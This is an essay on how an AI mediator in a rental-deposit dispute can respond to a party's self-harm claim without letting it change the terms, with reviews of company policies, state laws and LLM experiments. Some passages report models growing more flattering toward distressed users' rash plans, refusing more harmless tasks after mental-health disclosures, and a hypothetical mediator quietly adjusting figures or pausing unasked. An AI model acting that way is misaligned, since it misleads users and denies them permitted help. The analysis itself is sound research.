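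### Why bluffing stops paying

Suppose someone who is not in distress is thinking of making a false claim. Let c be what the lie costs them, counting discomfort, effort and possible embarrassment. Let v be what the protective response is worth to them, and g the improvement in the substantive decision that they expect the claim to bring. The false claim pays if

v + g > c.

Invariance makes g zero, so a false claim benefits the person only if v > c, meaning they value the protective response more than what they lose by lying. This condition doesn't depend on the amount in dispute, so the result is the same for a $2,000 deposit and a $200,000 contract. Under bundling, g would usually grow with the stakes.

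The mediator does not have to know who is lying for this to work. A tenant in danger may value the same conversation highly and can get it without lying, so people keep making true claims but make few false ones. The probability p that a claim is true therefore stays high, and an emergency call-out can remain worthwhile for the few people who need one.

However, g is what people expect to gain, which may differ from what they would get. A tenant who has seen companies give refunds to whoever sounds most desperate may try the same thing here. The service therefore has to tell both parties the rule before they start, and then keep to it. Even occasional exceptions can encourage many false claims. In the earlier model of 1,000 disputants, if the mediator gives way in one case in ten and adds 500 dollars, a claim is worth 50 dollars on average. About 25 people then make false claims, and p falls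 from 100% to about 45%.

The rule also binds only the mediator. A landlord who reads the tenant's message may offer more out of kindness or fear, which gives the tenant a reason to bluff. A private channel for talking about safety helps, because the mediator doesn't have to pass the message on, but the tenant can still post it where the landlord will see it. It would be wrong to forbid the landlord to be generous, but the mediator can avoid suggesting a higher offer, make clear that its own proposal has not changed, and ask the landlord to confirm any new offer the next day. Even with these steps, the tenant would still have some incentive to bluff.

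If some people in distress would speak up only for money, they will stay silent when reporting distress can't change the decision. But the same rule may encourage others to speak up. A tenant may worry that admitting to a crisis will make them look unstable or dishonest in the dispute. A mediator that follows the rule can truthfully promise that the admission won't count against them.

### What the support should not depend on

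Support should not depend on whether the mediator believes the claim. The threshold probability for sending a supportive message with a crisis number was about 0.1%, so the mediator sends one whether it thinks the claim is 90% or 2% likely to be true. In either case, it also asks about danger and listens to the answer. The threshold for calling an ambulance is much higher, so the mediator needs the tenant's answers before it considers calling one.

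Support should not depend on good conduct either. The tenant may have insulted the landlord, altered a photograph of the carpet or made five distress claims this month. The altered photograph can count against them in the dispute, but it is not a reason to withhold a crisis number. Anthropic applied a similar principle when it gave its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations in its consumer chat interfaces. It directed the models not to use this ability when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. An abusive user could exploit the exception by claiming to be at risk, but would gain little, because users can start a new conversation immediately after Claude ends one. A mediator could remove an abusive tenant from the joint conversation and stay available to them in private.

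The tenant should also get the same support whether they accept the 1,200 dollars, refuse it or leave to go to court. A mediator that promises to talk about the tenant's feelings once the deposit is settled makes its support a reward for settling. A service can also tie support to the outcome by accident if its software closes the conversation when both parties sign, perhaps just after the tenant has learned that they will not get the rent money.

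### What each response is worth to a bluffer

The incentive argument holds only if v is small, and v depends on the response. The table ranks responses by how much they would appeal to a tenant who is not in distress, from least to most. The order is a judgement about a typical deposit dispute, since nobody appears to have measured these values.

| Protective response | Worth to a tenant who is not in distress | How it could affect the terms | Repair |
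|---|---|---|---|
| Alert to a third person | Usually less than nothing | The contact might lobby the landlord | Leave the dispute out of the alert |
| Questions about safety | Slightly less than nothing | The answers might colour later proposals | Keep the answers away from the drafting |
| Crisis number | Nothing, since anyone can look it up | It does not | None needed |
| Listening | A little, more if they are lonely | The landlord cannot answer what the tenant says | Take facts back to the joint conversation |
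| Softer tone | A little | The landlord may conclude that the mediator has taken sides | Use the same tone with both |
| Private session | Something | The tenant can argue the case unopposed | Discuss only safety there |
| A human taking over | Often something | A person may have discretion to pay more | Give that person no power over the terms |
| Pause | Anything from a loss to hundreds of dollars | Delay favours one side | Preserve both sides' positions |

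A crisis number comes closest to the ideal. Crisis lines are independent organisations, and OpenAI tells users that crisis line staff cannot open a ChatGPT account or fix a problem with the product. A counsellor who talks to the tenant would also have no say over the deposit.

Safety questions are harder to separate from the dispute, because a language model that reads the answers may let them influence its next proposal. Earlier answers should sometimes affect later responses. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to interpret apparently ordinary requests in light of earlier signs of distress, since they may mean something different when they come from a person in danger. For the mediator, the same memory could help it detect that the tenant is getting worse, but could also move its proposed figure from 1,200 dollars to 1,400. The developer can reduce this risk by using one process for the safety conversation,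 with its full history, and another to draft proposals from the lease, the photographs, the offers and any new facts about the carpet, without access to that conversation. Someone still has to decide which sentences contain facts about the carpet, and a careless filter could leave out the cleaning receipt.

Listening to someone's distress can give them a chance to argue their case, even if nobody intends it. A tenant explaining why they feel desperate will naturally describe the landlord's behaviour, and ten minutes of doing so in private gives them an advantage over a landlord who hasn't had the same chance. The mediator shouldn't interrupt someone in distress to exclude parts of their story. It can hear them out and later ask them to put any factual points to the landlord, so the landlord can reply.

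People often ask for a human because a human can make exceptions. If the employee who takes over from the mediator can approve another 300 dollars, a distress claim becomes a way to reach that employee. The service could have one person support the tenant while another finishes the dispute, with the 1,200-dollar proposal already on record. A small company with only one person available can still record the proposal before the handover and require a written reason, unrelated to the distress, for any change. This doesn't guarantee that the decision stays the same, since people can find acceptable reasons for what they already want to do, but it makes any change visible.

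### When delay favours one side

A pause can be worth money to a claimant even when the terms stay the same. Suppose the dispute is about when a tenant must move out of a flat that rents for 300 dollars a week. A week's pause gives the tenant a week of free housing. In the model of 1,000 disputants, 147 people who are not in distress would make a false claim for 300 dollars, and p would fall to 12%. That is below the illustrative 17% threshold for an emergency call-out, so the free week would do the same damage as a cash concession.

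In the deposit case, delay favours the landlord, who is holding the money. A tenant who needs it for next month's rent could be worse off because they told the mediator about their distress, and might decide to say nothing next time. The landlord would have a reason to claim distress to keep the money longer.

The usual fix is a pause that preserves both sides' positions. Offers stay open, deadlines move back by the length of the pause, and any rent or interest keeps accruing. In the move-out dispute, the tenant would owe 300 dollars for the extra week. If the week is worth 340 dollars to a bluffer, a false claim gains them only 40 dollars. About 20 people would still make false claims for that amount, and p would rise back to about 50%.

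Money does not always make up for a delay. If the landlord has promised the flat to a family who arrive on Saturday, an extra week's rent will not give them somewhere to live. Putting a disputed deposit in a neutral account stops the landlord from benefiting from the delay, but the tenant still can't use it to pay rent. When a date matters this much, the mediator should pause the conversation without changing the date.

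Short pauses avoid most of the difficulty. At 300 dollars a week, an hour is worth less than two dollars. The mediator can stop bargaining for an hour whenever anyone claims distress, and ask both sides before agreeing to anything longer. A tenant who is desperate to be finished may want to accept a bad offer immediately, so it is also sensible for both sides to wait until the next morning to sign. That gives each of them a night to reconsider, which slightly favors whoever needs it more.

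### What a mediator has to keep the same

A judge or a refund system makes a decision that one can compare with and without the distress claim. A mediator only influences what other people agree to, and it could go on proposing 1,200 dollars while steering the landlord towards 1,600. Invariance for a mediator has to cover at least these parts of its behaviour:

- **Proposals.** The amounts, payment dates and conditions stay the same, and so does the choice of which options to put forward at all.
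- **Framing.** The landlord could hear that they would keep 800 dollars for the carpet, or that they would have to give back 60% of the deposit. The terms are identical, but the landlord may find one description easier to accept.
- **Order of speaking.** If the mediator would have asked the tenant for the first offer, it still does. Asking the landlord instead invites an opening concession.
- **Pressure to settle.** The mediator does not start warning the landlord about court costs, or remarking that the dispute has gone on long enough, because the tenant is in distress.

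The mediator is meant to change its manner towards the tenant as part of the protective response, so the messages to the landlord are the best place to look for leaks. A developer could take a set of past disputes, remove the distress claim from one copy of each, run the mediator on both copies, and compare every term it proposes and every message it sends to the landlord. A language model's output varies between runs, so the comparison needs many runs, and each proposal should appear equally often with and without the claim.

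### A reply to the tenant

Suppose the tenant has written to the mediator privately, in the United States, on a service that has no way of sending help. The mediator might answer:

> Thank you for telling me. I've paused work on the deposit because I want to know whether you're safe. Is anyone with you? Are you thinking about hurting or killing yourself? If you are, I'll keep talking with you and help you think about who could be with you tonight. I can't see where you are or send anyone to you, so if you might act on these thoughts soon, please call 911. You can also call or text 988 at any hour to reach a crisis counselor, who has no connection with this dispute. I'd like to hear what has been happening, and you can keep writing to me even if you don't want to deal with the deposit any more today. What you tell me about how you feel won't raise or lower what I propose. The offers will stay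 open while we talk, and I haven't shown your message to your landlord.

The reply asks about suicide directly, as a crisis counsellor would, and explains what will happen if the tenant answers honestly. It also invites the tenant to keep talking, which the model in the therapists' evaluation did in only 14% of its replies. Several sentences are promises that the operator has to arrange in advance to keep. If offers on the service expire automatically after 24 hours, the mediator cannot truthfully say that they will stay open.

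There is a good case for including one plain sentence about the money in the mediator's first reply. The tenant has tied their safety to the deposit, and without that sentence they may wonder whether the next answer will win or lose them 800 dollars. Once the tenant has said they are in danger, they should not have to read anything about proposals, and the mediator should leave the money out until the tenant raises it.

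### What companies and states make automatic

Companies that run large chatbots already automate some protective responses, mostly those that someone faking distress would gain least from. For example, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct anyone who expresses suicidal intent to professional help, including 988 in the United States and Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and nobody has to approve the referral or believe the user first.

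A referral may achieve little. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to Sophie Rottenberg before her death, but that it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that AI tools do not connect people at risk with the right kind of intervention. A mediator should still give the number, since doing so takes almost no effort, but its operator shouldn't count the tenant as helped just because the mediator displayed it.

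OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature goes further and leaves the more intrusive step, alerting another person, to human reviewers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. Automated systems then look for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. If they find it, ChatGPT automatically tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send the alert, aiming to finish its review within an hour.

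OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that human review and alerts happen only after the user has received the notice. The alert gives only the general reason for concern, with no part of the conversation, and includes a warning that the system may have misread the situation. The design fits the separation proposal well, because the reviewers decide only whether to send an alert. A tenant who is bluffing would gain no money and would have to explain themselves to a worried friend.

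But the feature would rarely reach the tenant. The tenant would need to have nominated a contact beforehand, and that person would need to have accepted. OpenAI offers the feature on personal ChatGPT accounts but not in its shared workspaces for businesses and schools, so someone using a separate mediation service would not have it there. Alerts can also fail. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of such failures in the related system for teenagers, which can notify parents about a linked account.

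In Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat application, a banner automatically directs users to crisis services in their region when Anthropic's systems detect that they may be expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The banner also appears for fiction centred on suicide. A novelist may spend a second reading a false alarm, but that is reasonable because it avoids having to decide who is really writing a novel. Anthropic relies on Claude's training for the rest of the response, such as remaining supportive and encouraging the user to talk to people they trust. Its protocol does not mention alerting a third person. The banner is part of Claude.ai, so a company that built a mediator on a Claude model should expect to provide its own.

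OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, leaves more to the model's judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the guidance around five values, including honesty, care and minimising harm. Values this general do not automatically require any particular step, and they can conflict when a model serves two people in a dispute. Care for the tenant might seem to favour a higher figure, while honesty with the landlord rules out a hidden adjustment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not show what the model should do in hard cases.

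Two passages that Mowshowitz quotes do bear on the tenant's message. The first warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, and recommends raising considerations for the person to think about. A mediator following that advice would not conclude that the tenant needed the money and quietly add 300 dollars. Under the second, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. That rule is about the model's own actions, but a mediator applying the same caution would not ignore the tenant just because the message read like a test.

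State laws are more specific. New York's law on AI companions, in force since 5 November 2025, was the first of its kind, according to Davis Polk (2025). It requires operators to take reasonable measures to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), to refer users to crisis services when they identify a risk. The California Legislature barred operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol that includes a crisis referral. Oregon's law requires platforms to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and immediately connect users with resources such as 988, according to Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026).

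MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states that had enacted such laws by mid-2026, but names only eleven. All the laws require a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts or self-harm by referring the user to crisis resources. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend this to threats against other people, and Georgia and Washington to self-harm linked to eating disorders. State laws are thus making detection and referral automatic, but mainly for chatbots that offer companionship. Most of the laws exempt customer service and commerce tools, so they probably would not cover a deposit mediator. The requirements also concern only the protective response, and would not stop an operator from also giving distressed users better terms.

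A California bill, AB 1988, would make a pause automatic too. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the 14 April 2026 version. It defines a "credible crisis expression" as a statement that in context reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. After the first, the chatbot would acknowledge the user's distress, display the 988 crisis line and warn that another within 72 hours would suspend the conversation. After a second, it would stop conversing until a human moderator had reviewed the case and documented a decision. The operator could not describe the pause as a punishment.

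Hardly anyone would gain by triggering that pause in a companion chatbot. The bill excludes bots that companies use only for customer service or business operations, and copying the rule to those bots would be risky. With a mediator bot, for example, two messages from either side could halt the negotiation until an employee had time to look at it, and a tenant due to move out on Friday might benefit greatly from the delay. The bill's previous version set the pause at 20 minutes, which would be worth less than a dollar to that tenant.

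## Whether language models' decisions move when users express distress

An operator can instruct a mediator to ignore distress when it works out a proposal, but a language model's answer may depend on anything in the text it reads. Running the same disputes many times with and without a distress claim shows whether the instruction works. If D(x, m) is the spread of decisions that a model produces from facts x and an accompanying message m, invariance requires

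D(x, distressed message) = D(x, neutral message).

The test needs a neutral message because any extra text can change what a model does. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) 176 harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, refused 27.8% of them when the user sent only the task, and 38.1% when the user first mentioned having an office job and liking books and films. If that introduction had also mentioned distress, a tester without a neutral message for comparison would have attributed the whole change to the distress.

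A mediator can also pass this test for bad reasons. If it proposes 1,200 dollars in every dispute, it passes without reading the lease, so the tester must also change a relevant fact and check that the proposal changes. It also passes if it overlooks the tenant's message, which is a real possibility. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk and Refusal* that inattention was the main source of risk in eight models' replies to people who disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The tester therefore has to score the protective response separately.

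### Advice about rash decisions

Shin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, tested whether distress makes models more willing to endorse a bad idea. They wrote three scenarios in which an office worker wants to quit a job on weak evidence. In the first, a 29-year-old plans to become a full-time writer with about 500 followers, $75 a month from writing and six months of savings. In another, the worker wants to borrow money to expand a three-month-old online shop, and in the other, to emigrate without a concrete plan.

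The simulated user gave the same facts in one of three ways. The "cold" version put them all in a single message, the neutral version spread them over several messages, and the distress version also spread them out but added burnout, loneliness and desperation. For instance, the would-be writer doubted they could hold on without writing. In every version, the user then announced their decision and asked the model to agree. After the model replied, the user told it to just say that things would be fine. Six models each went through every version of every scenario six times, for a total of 324 conversations.

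Another model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for how strongly they encouraged the plan, without being told which version it was reading. The average score was 12.2 for the cold version, 18.6 for the neutral one and 31.5 for the distress one. The difference between cold and neutral was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). Distress added 12.9 points to the neutral score (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 19.7).

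| Model | Neutral | Distress | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | No |

Paying for a better model did not reliably help, since the largest increase came from Google's top model. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. One of its replies included questions about whether the user really wanted to go abroad or to escape from home, and whether exhaustion lay behind the wish for reassurance.

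The effect is probably real, because it appeared in all three scenarios and was about as large when a model from a different company scored the replies. It is less clear what changed in the replies, because the score mixes warmth with substance. The score adds up eight items worth up to four points each. Four are encouragement, optimism, praise and a supportive tone, and the other four are warnings, which count in reverse. If distress raised each of the first four by one point, the score would rise by 4/32, or 12.5 points, even if the model kept all its warnings. That is almost the whole effect, and a kinder tone is appropriate for someone who is burnt out. Shin and colleagues report only the total, so readers cannot tell how much of the change was kindness and how much was worse advice.

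The distress was also relevant to the decision. Burnout is a reason to leave a job, even if it doesn't justify living on 75 dollars a month, so a sensible adviser might have changed their advice a little too.

### Decisions under explicit rules

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found almost no effect in a very different kind of task. They had eight models apply written rules to nine cases involving grade appeals, loans and emergency triage. In a mortgage case, the rules require a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672. One version adds a vivid account of insecure housing and personal danger, and another adds a passage of about the same length on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden. The model should refuse the mortgage in both versions because neither passage changes the credit score.

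A third version, the evidence control, raises the score to 700, so the model should approve. Without this control, a model that refused everyone would appear resistant to emotion. The models passed 82.2% of these checks overall, and 97% to 100% in the financial and medical cases. They passed only 44.1% and 55.3% in two of the grade appeals, so an unchanged decision in those two is weaker evidence that a model read the case properly and resisted the story.

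Across 16,564 valid responses, the emotional stories changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.4. Chun and Elkins express this as a Cohen's h of 0.003. Cohen's h measures the gap between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, as

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂.

When the proportions are near 50%, an h of 0.003 is a gap of about 0.15 percentage points. The decision differed in only 2.9% of matched pairs, so few sympathetic and harsh changes could have cancelled out to produce the near-zero average. Slightly more than half of those differences went against the applicant.

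Under the rules given to the models, hardship stories were inadmissible, so the models may only have been following instructions. To test this, Chun and Elkins deleted that rule and placed the story among the facts of the case. Favourable decisions rose by 2.4 points, with a confidence interval from −1.1 to 5.8. The rise could be due to chance, but the interval also includes a five-point rise, which would matter to a lender with thousands of applicants.

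They later added five immigration cases, in which emotional stories raised favourable decisions by 0.8 points (0.4 to 1.1). The effect was too consistent to be chance, but it was too small to matter much. The most harrowing stories, about torture and persecution, had no effect in an asylum case that depended on a filing deadline. The largest shift was 2.1 points, in a citizenship case about how long the applicant had been physically present in the country.

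The models' steadiness is well supported, but Chun and Elkins's conclusion that the models were roughly 100 times steadier than people is not. No person decided these cases, and the h of 0.3 to 0.8 that they give for people comes from other experiments, including 48 studies of jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence. Such evidence can be a good guide to whether a defendant is guilty, so a juror who uses it is making a different mistake from a loan officer who is moved by a sad story.

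### Which kind of decision a mediator makes

The two results are compatible. The office workers wanted advice, and no rule determined the right answer, while the mortgage decision only required comparing 672 with 680. Emotion can more easily affect an answer that depends on judgement. Chun and Elkins found a hint of this when they tested three deliberately ambiguous cases. In one, the decision depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", and an emotional story raised the rate of favourable decisions by 8.2 points, although chance could explain the increase (−1.5 to 17.9).

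The experiments differed in other ways, any of which might explain part of the gap. They had no model in common. The office workers talked to the model over several messages, while each loan applicant's case was presented all at once. A scale from 0 to 100 can also show a small change that a yes-or-no decision would miss. A model could become much more inclined to approve the mortgage and still refuse it because the score is too low.

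A mediator's proposal is more like the advice. It can be any figure from zero to $2,000, so a little sympathy could move it by $50. Hale and Gratch instructed the mediator they tested to be neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement, but gave it no formula for the terms. Customer service falls in between. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, the agent's instructions cap a refund at the price paid, but also require it to consider the customer's emotion before replying and let it judge whether a problem was severe enough to justify a refund.

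When no rule fixes the amount, language models give different sums depending on why a person is in need. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) reports how 14 models allocated money to people in need. On average, they gave 469 dollars more to people whose need had structural causes than to people who seemed to have caused it themselves, and 691 dollars more to that second group than to people whose need had a stigmatised cause. The cause of a need is different from distress, and some donors would consider it a fair factor. Still, differences of that size suggest that a person's story could sway a mediator without a formula far more than a loan officer with one.

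A developer could reduce the risk by giving the mediator a rule, such as charging tenants for the remaining value of what they damage. If the carpet would cost 1,600 dollars to replace and had half its useful life left, the deduction would be 800 dollars, leaving the proposed 1,200. Someone still has to decide whether the stain is damage or ordinary wear, and distress could affect that judgement. But the mediator could change the figure only by changing its finding about the carpet, which the landlord could see and dispute.

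### Acting desperate in a negotiation

Researchers have also studied emotion by making language models bargain with each other. In an early and much-cited paper, *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 bargain against another copy of itself that they had told to fake desperation and beg. Begging improved that copy's payoff by about 20%. In a game where two players must agree on how to split the first player's 100 dollars, the second player almost never got more than half without begging, but did so far more often when it begged.

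Later experiments have had mixed results. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025), the models haggled over an item that cost the seller 40 units of play money and was worth 60 to the buyer. Buyers told to act desperate paid 46.74 on average, compared with 50.99 for buyers with no assigned personality, a saving of about a fifth of the 20 units at stake. Sellers told to act desperate gained nothing. Buyers told to be ruthlessly competitive paid slightly less than the desperate buyers, 46.38 on average, which suggests that pushing hard may matter more than arousing pity.

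In *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026), showing distress mostly hurt buyers. Five models bargained over 350 real products, with the buyer and seller each assigned an emotion or none. Neutral buyers reached a deal in 15.3% of negotiations, sad buyers in 6.4% and fearful buyers in 3.5%. All the rates are low partly because half the buyers had budgets below what the product had cost the seller. Fearful buyers who reached a deal got a bigger average discount than neutral buyers, 17.4% against 8.6%.

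None of these experiments isolates the listener's response to distress. The researchers created the emotion by instructing the speaker, which could change the offers the speaker made and accepted as well as its wording. A buyer told to be sad may give up sooner, for example. Testing whether distress changes a seller's decisions would require sending the seller the same offer with and without the distress. The sellers were also protecting their own profit, unlike a mediator, and the experiments used models that companies have since replaced.

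### When distress counts against the person

Invariance also fails if a distressed person gets less help than a calm one would. When Yildirim added a sentence disclosing a mental health condition to the user's introduction, Claude Opus 4.5's refusals of harmless tasks rose from 38.1% to 46.0%, or 14 more tasks out of 176. Refusals rose from 27.8% to 32.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 13.1% to 15.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The effects were modest, and not all remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Having a condition is also different from being in crisis. But a tenant who mentioned depression and was then refused help drafting a reply to the landlord would be worse off for disclosing it.

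Emotional appeals can make a model harsher too. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models make 432,000 decisions as jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement in which the defendant appealed for sympathy, gave a justification or expressed remorse. For most models, the verdict stayed the same between 70% and 86% of the time, but the statements made verdicts harsher on average for 15 of the 20 models. Claude Opus 4.6 became more lenient in 7.9% of comparisons and harsher in 13.7%.

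Since those statements contained arguments as well as emotion, a juror might have penalized a weak excuse and ignored the emotion. There was no neutral statement of the same length to separate the two effects. Still, the result suggests that a distress claim may hurt the person who makes it. A mediator, for example, might take the tenant's message as a sign of a weak case and lower its proposal.

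*Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) reports a more protective kind of failure. In 900 sessions, a simulated user told one of three models that the day had felt like dying, then described being treated as past their prime at 30. The user then asked which luxury item would impress people, where to meet someone famous, or how to lose weight. GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1 usually said that the purchase, partner or new body would not solve the problem, then helped the user pursue it anyway. They gave this kind of help in 91% and 99% of sessions, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none of its 300 sessions and instead asked about the distress, often with several questions in one reply.

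Lee treats the first pattern as a failure, in which a model gives in after sympathising with the user's sense of injustice. But every session opened with the same two distressed messages, so the experiment cannot show that distress made any model more willing to help. GPT and Grok might have given a calm user the same shopping advice, in which case their advice was invariant and they had only added some concern. Claude might have helped a calm user choose a bag and withheld that help because of the distress, which would be a failure of invariance that disadvantaged the user. It might also have discouraged anyone who wanted a bag to win respect. Running the last message on its own would have largely settled this. The 900 sessions also come from only three scripted conversations, each repeated 100 times per model, so they show that the models behaved consistently but not how they would treat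 other requests.

This kind of caution could do harm in a mediation. If a mediator decided the tenant was too upset to discuss money and stopped making proposals, it would impose a pause that the tenant had not asked for and that favours the landlord.

### The experiment that is missing

Nobody appears to have published a test of how a self-harm claim by one of two parties affects an AI mediator's proposals. The closest studies used simulated users, and companies have since released newer models than those tested. Simulation is hard to avoid because provoking a crisis for an experiment would be wrong. A developer could run the missing test with simulated parties in a few days.

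It would start with about 100 disputes, some clear-cut and some finely balanced, because distress is most likely to matter when the evidence leaves room for judgement. The tester would stop each dispute just before the mediator's first proposal and add one of five messages from the tenant. In the deposit case, they would look like this:

| Message from the tenant | Proposal | Protective response |
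|---|---|---|
| Neutral remarks | Baseline | None needed |
| Distress claim that does not mention the deposit | Same as baseline | Full |
| Distress claim tied to losing the deposit | Same as baseline | Full |
| Neutral remarks and a carpet-cleaning receipt | Higher than baseline | None needed |
| Distress claim and the same receipt | Same as with the receipt alone | Full |

The messages should be about equally long. Comparing the second and third rows shows whether tying the claim to money makes a difference. The last row tests whether the mediator still takes real evidence into account when it arrives with a distress claim. In another set of runs, the landlord should send matching messages, because a mediator might favour whichever party sounds more desperate, or might respond to distress only from tenants.

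The main measurement is the amount the mediator proposes. A simulated landlord should then reply, so that the tester can see whether the mediator presses harder for concessions even when it proposes the same amount. People who do not know which message the tenant sent should judge the mediator's messages to the landlord. Clinicians should rate the protective response on a separate scale, to avoid mixing warmth with substance as Shin and colleagues' score does.

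The tester should decide in advance how large a difference is too large, say 20 dollars, or 1% of the deposit. Suppose the mediator's proposals in the same dispute vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 150 dollars. With five runs of each version of 100 disputes, or 500 runs per version, the margin of error on the average difference is

1.96 × 150 × √(2/500) ≈ 19 dollars,

provided that distress has a similar effect in every dispute. If the measured difference were close to zero, the tester could then rule out an average shift of more than about 20 dollars in either direction. Five runs of a single dispute would have a margin of about 186 dollars, so a developer who tried a few examples by hand could easily miss a shift of 100.

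The average difference can miss shifts in opposite directions. If distress led a mediator to add 300 dollars in half the disputes and take off 300 in the other half, the average difference would be zero. To catch this, the tester can measure the size of the difference between the distressed and neutral proposals in each dispute, ignoring its direction, and compare it with the same measure for two sets of neutral runs, where any excess is the effect of distress.

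The most useful variation would be to run everything twice with the same model, once with a formula for the deduction and once with only an instruction to be fair. If distress changed the proposals only in the second case, that would support the idea that explicit rules explain the difference between the mortgage decisions and the career advice. It would also give developers a strong reason to write the formula down.

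## When distress is relevant to the decision

A formula can keep distress out of the deposit decision because the tenant's state of mind has no bearing on the condition of the carpet. In other disputes, a mediator that ignored distress would be ignoring a relevant fact. A person may be too upset to understand a settlement, a rule may excuse people who were ill, or the decision itself may put someone in danger.

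### Consent from someone who cannot follow the terms

A settlement binds two people because both agreed to it, so it has no proper basis if one of them was too distressed to understand it. The *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) give American family mediators detailed guidance on this. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts and the American Bar Association revised them from a 2000 version. Under the standards, mediators must meet each party separately and in confidence to find out whether that person can make free and informed decisions and whether the process is likely to be safe. If they find an obstacle, they must explore changes to the process. They must suspend or end the mediation if they reasonably believe a party cannot take part safely and effectively. They must never press anyone to settle, and they should offer both parties time to reflect before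 signing. The standards have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them.

Distress affects whether there is an agreement at all, but it doesn't entitle the distressed person to better terms. A tenant who falsely claims to be too upset to continue therefore gains a delay at most, and the delay loses most of its value if the pause preserves both sides' positions. A mediator who stops should take reasonable steps to limit the harm to everyone involved. AFCC also lists using the mediation "to gain an advantage" among the reasons to end it. Read literally, that would cover nearly everyone who bargains, and it would be a poor reason to abandon a tenant who wants the money and is also in danger.

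Many people make sensible agreements while distressed, and a mediator that treated every distressed tenant as incapable would deprive them of a say in their own dispute. It can instead ask the tenant to explain the offer in their own words. A tenant who answers that they would get 1,200 dollars by Friday, or could refuse and go to court, has understood it. The question will not identify someone who understands the offer but accepts it because they no longer care what happens to them. That person needs the night's wait before signing, and probably a human to talk to.

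People can also claim incapacity afterwards. A tenant who accepts 1,200 dollars and regrets it has a motive to say they were in no state to agree. If the service lets either side withdraw before the next morning without giving a reason, nobody needs to claim distress to get out of a deal they dislike. After that deadline, the tenant should need evidence of their condition when they agreed.

### Illness as a ground for relief

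Some rules make hardship or illness a reason to help. A lender may suspend repayments for a borrower who has lost a job, and a court may postpone a trial for someone too ill to attend. Real illness should change the court's decision, so the court has to decide what counts as evidence of it. English judges are well practised at this, because people often ask for adjournments on medical grounds and often blame the stress of the case itself.

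The leading ruling is Levy v Ellis-Carr (2012), which the High Court quotes at length in *DL v SL* (2015). A man in a long-running bankruptcy dispute asked at the last moment to postpone a trial, offered no medical evidence and did not attend. The registrar went ahead without him. On appeal, he relied on a letter that a doctor had written on the day of the hearing, which is reproduced in suesspiciousminds' legal blog post *sick note* (2016). The doctor had found him "very distressed and upset with multiple problems", diagnosed anxiety and depression, and mentioned medication.

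Mr Justice Norris called the letter wholly inadequate. He wanted medical evidence to name the doctor, explain how well the doctor knew the patient, and give details of recent consultations. It should identify the condition and the particular features that prevent the person from taking part in the trial. It should also include a reasoned prognosis and give the court some confidence that the opinion is independent and based on a proper examination. The judge still decides, weighing the report alongside everything else, including how the person has conducted the case. The judge can also look for an arrangement short of an adjournment.

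The doctor's letter supported the man's claim to be distressed, but it did not explain why distress kept him from the courtroom. Similarly, even conclusive proof that the tenant was desperate would not be evidence about the carpet. Norris was less convincing when he reasoned that a man well enough to visit a doctor and ask for a letter could have come to court, because talking to a doctor for ten minutes is much easier than conducting a trial. But the ruling did not depend on that inference, since the man had sought adjournments at every stage and his own lawyers had chosen not to attend.

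Judges still apply the test strictly. Exall (2025), in *Applications to Adjourn a Trial Because of Ill Health*, describes a judge who refused to adjourn a trial already under way, because the medical evidence did not address some key issues. Courts show some leniency to people who have had little chance to prepare. *I Want an Adjournment Because I'm Ill* cites a 2001 ruling that a court should hesitate to refuse a first request to adjourn on medical grounds from someone without a lawyer.

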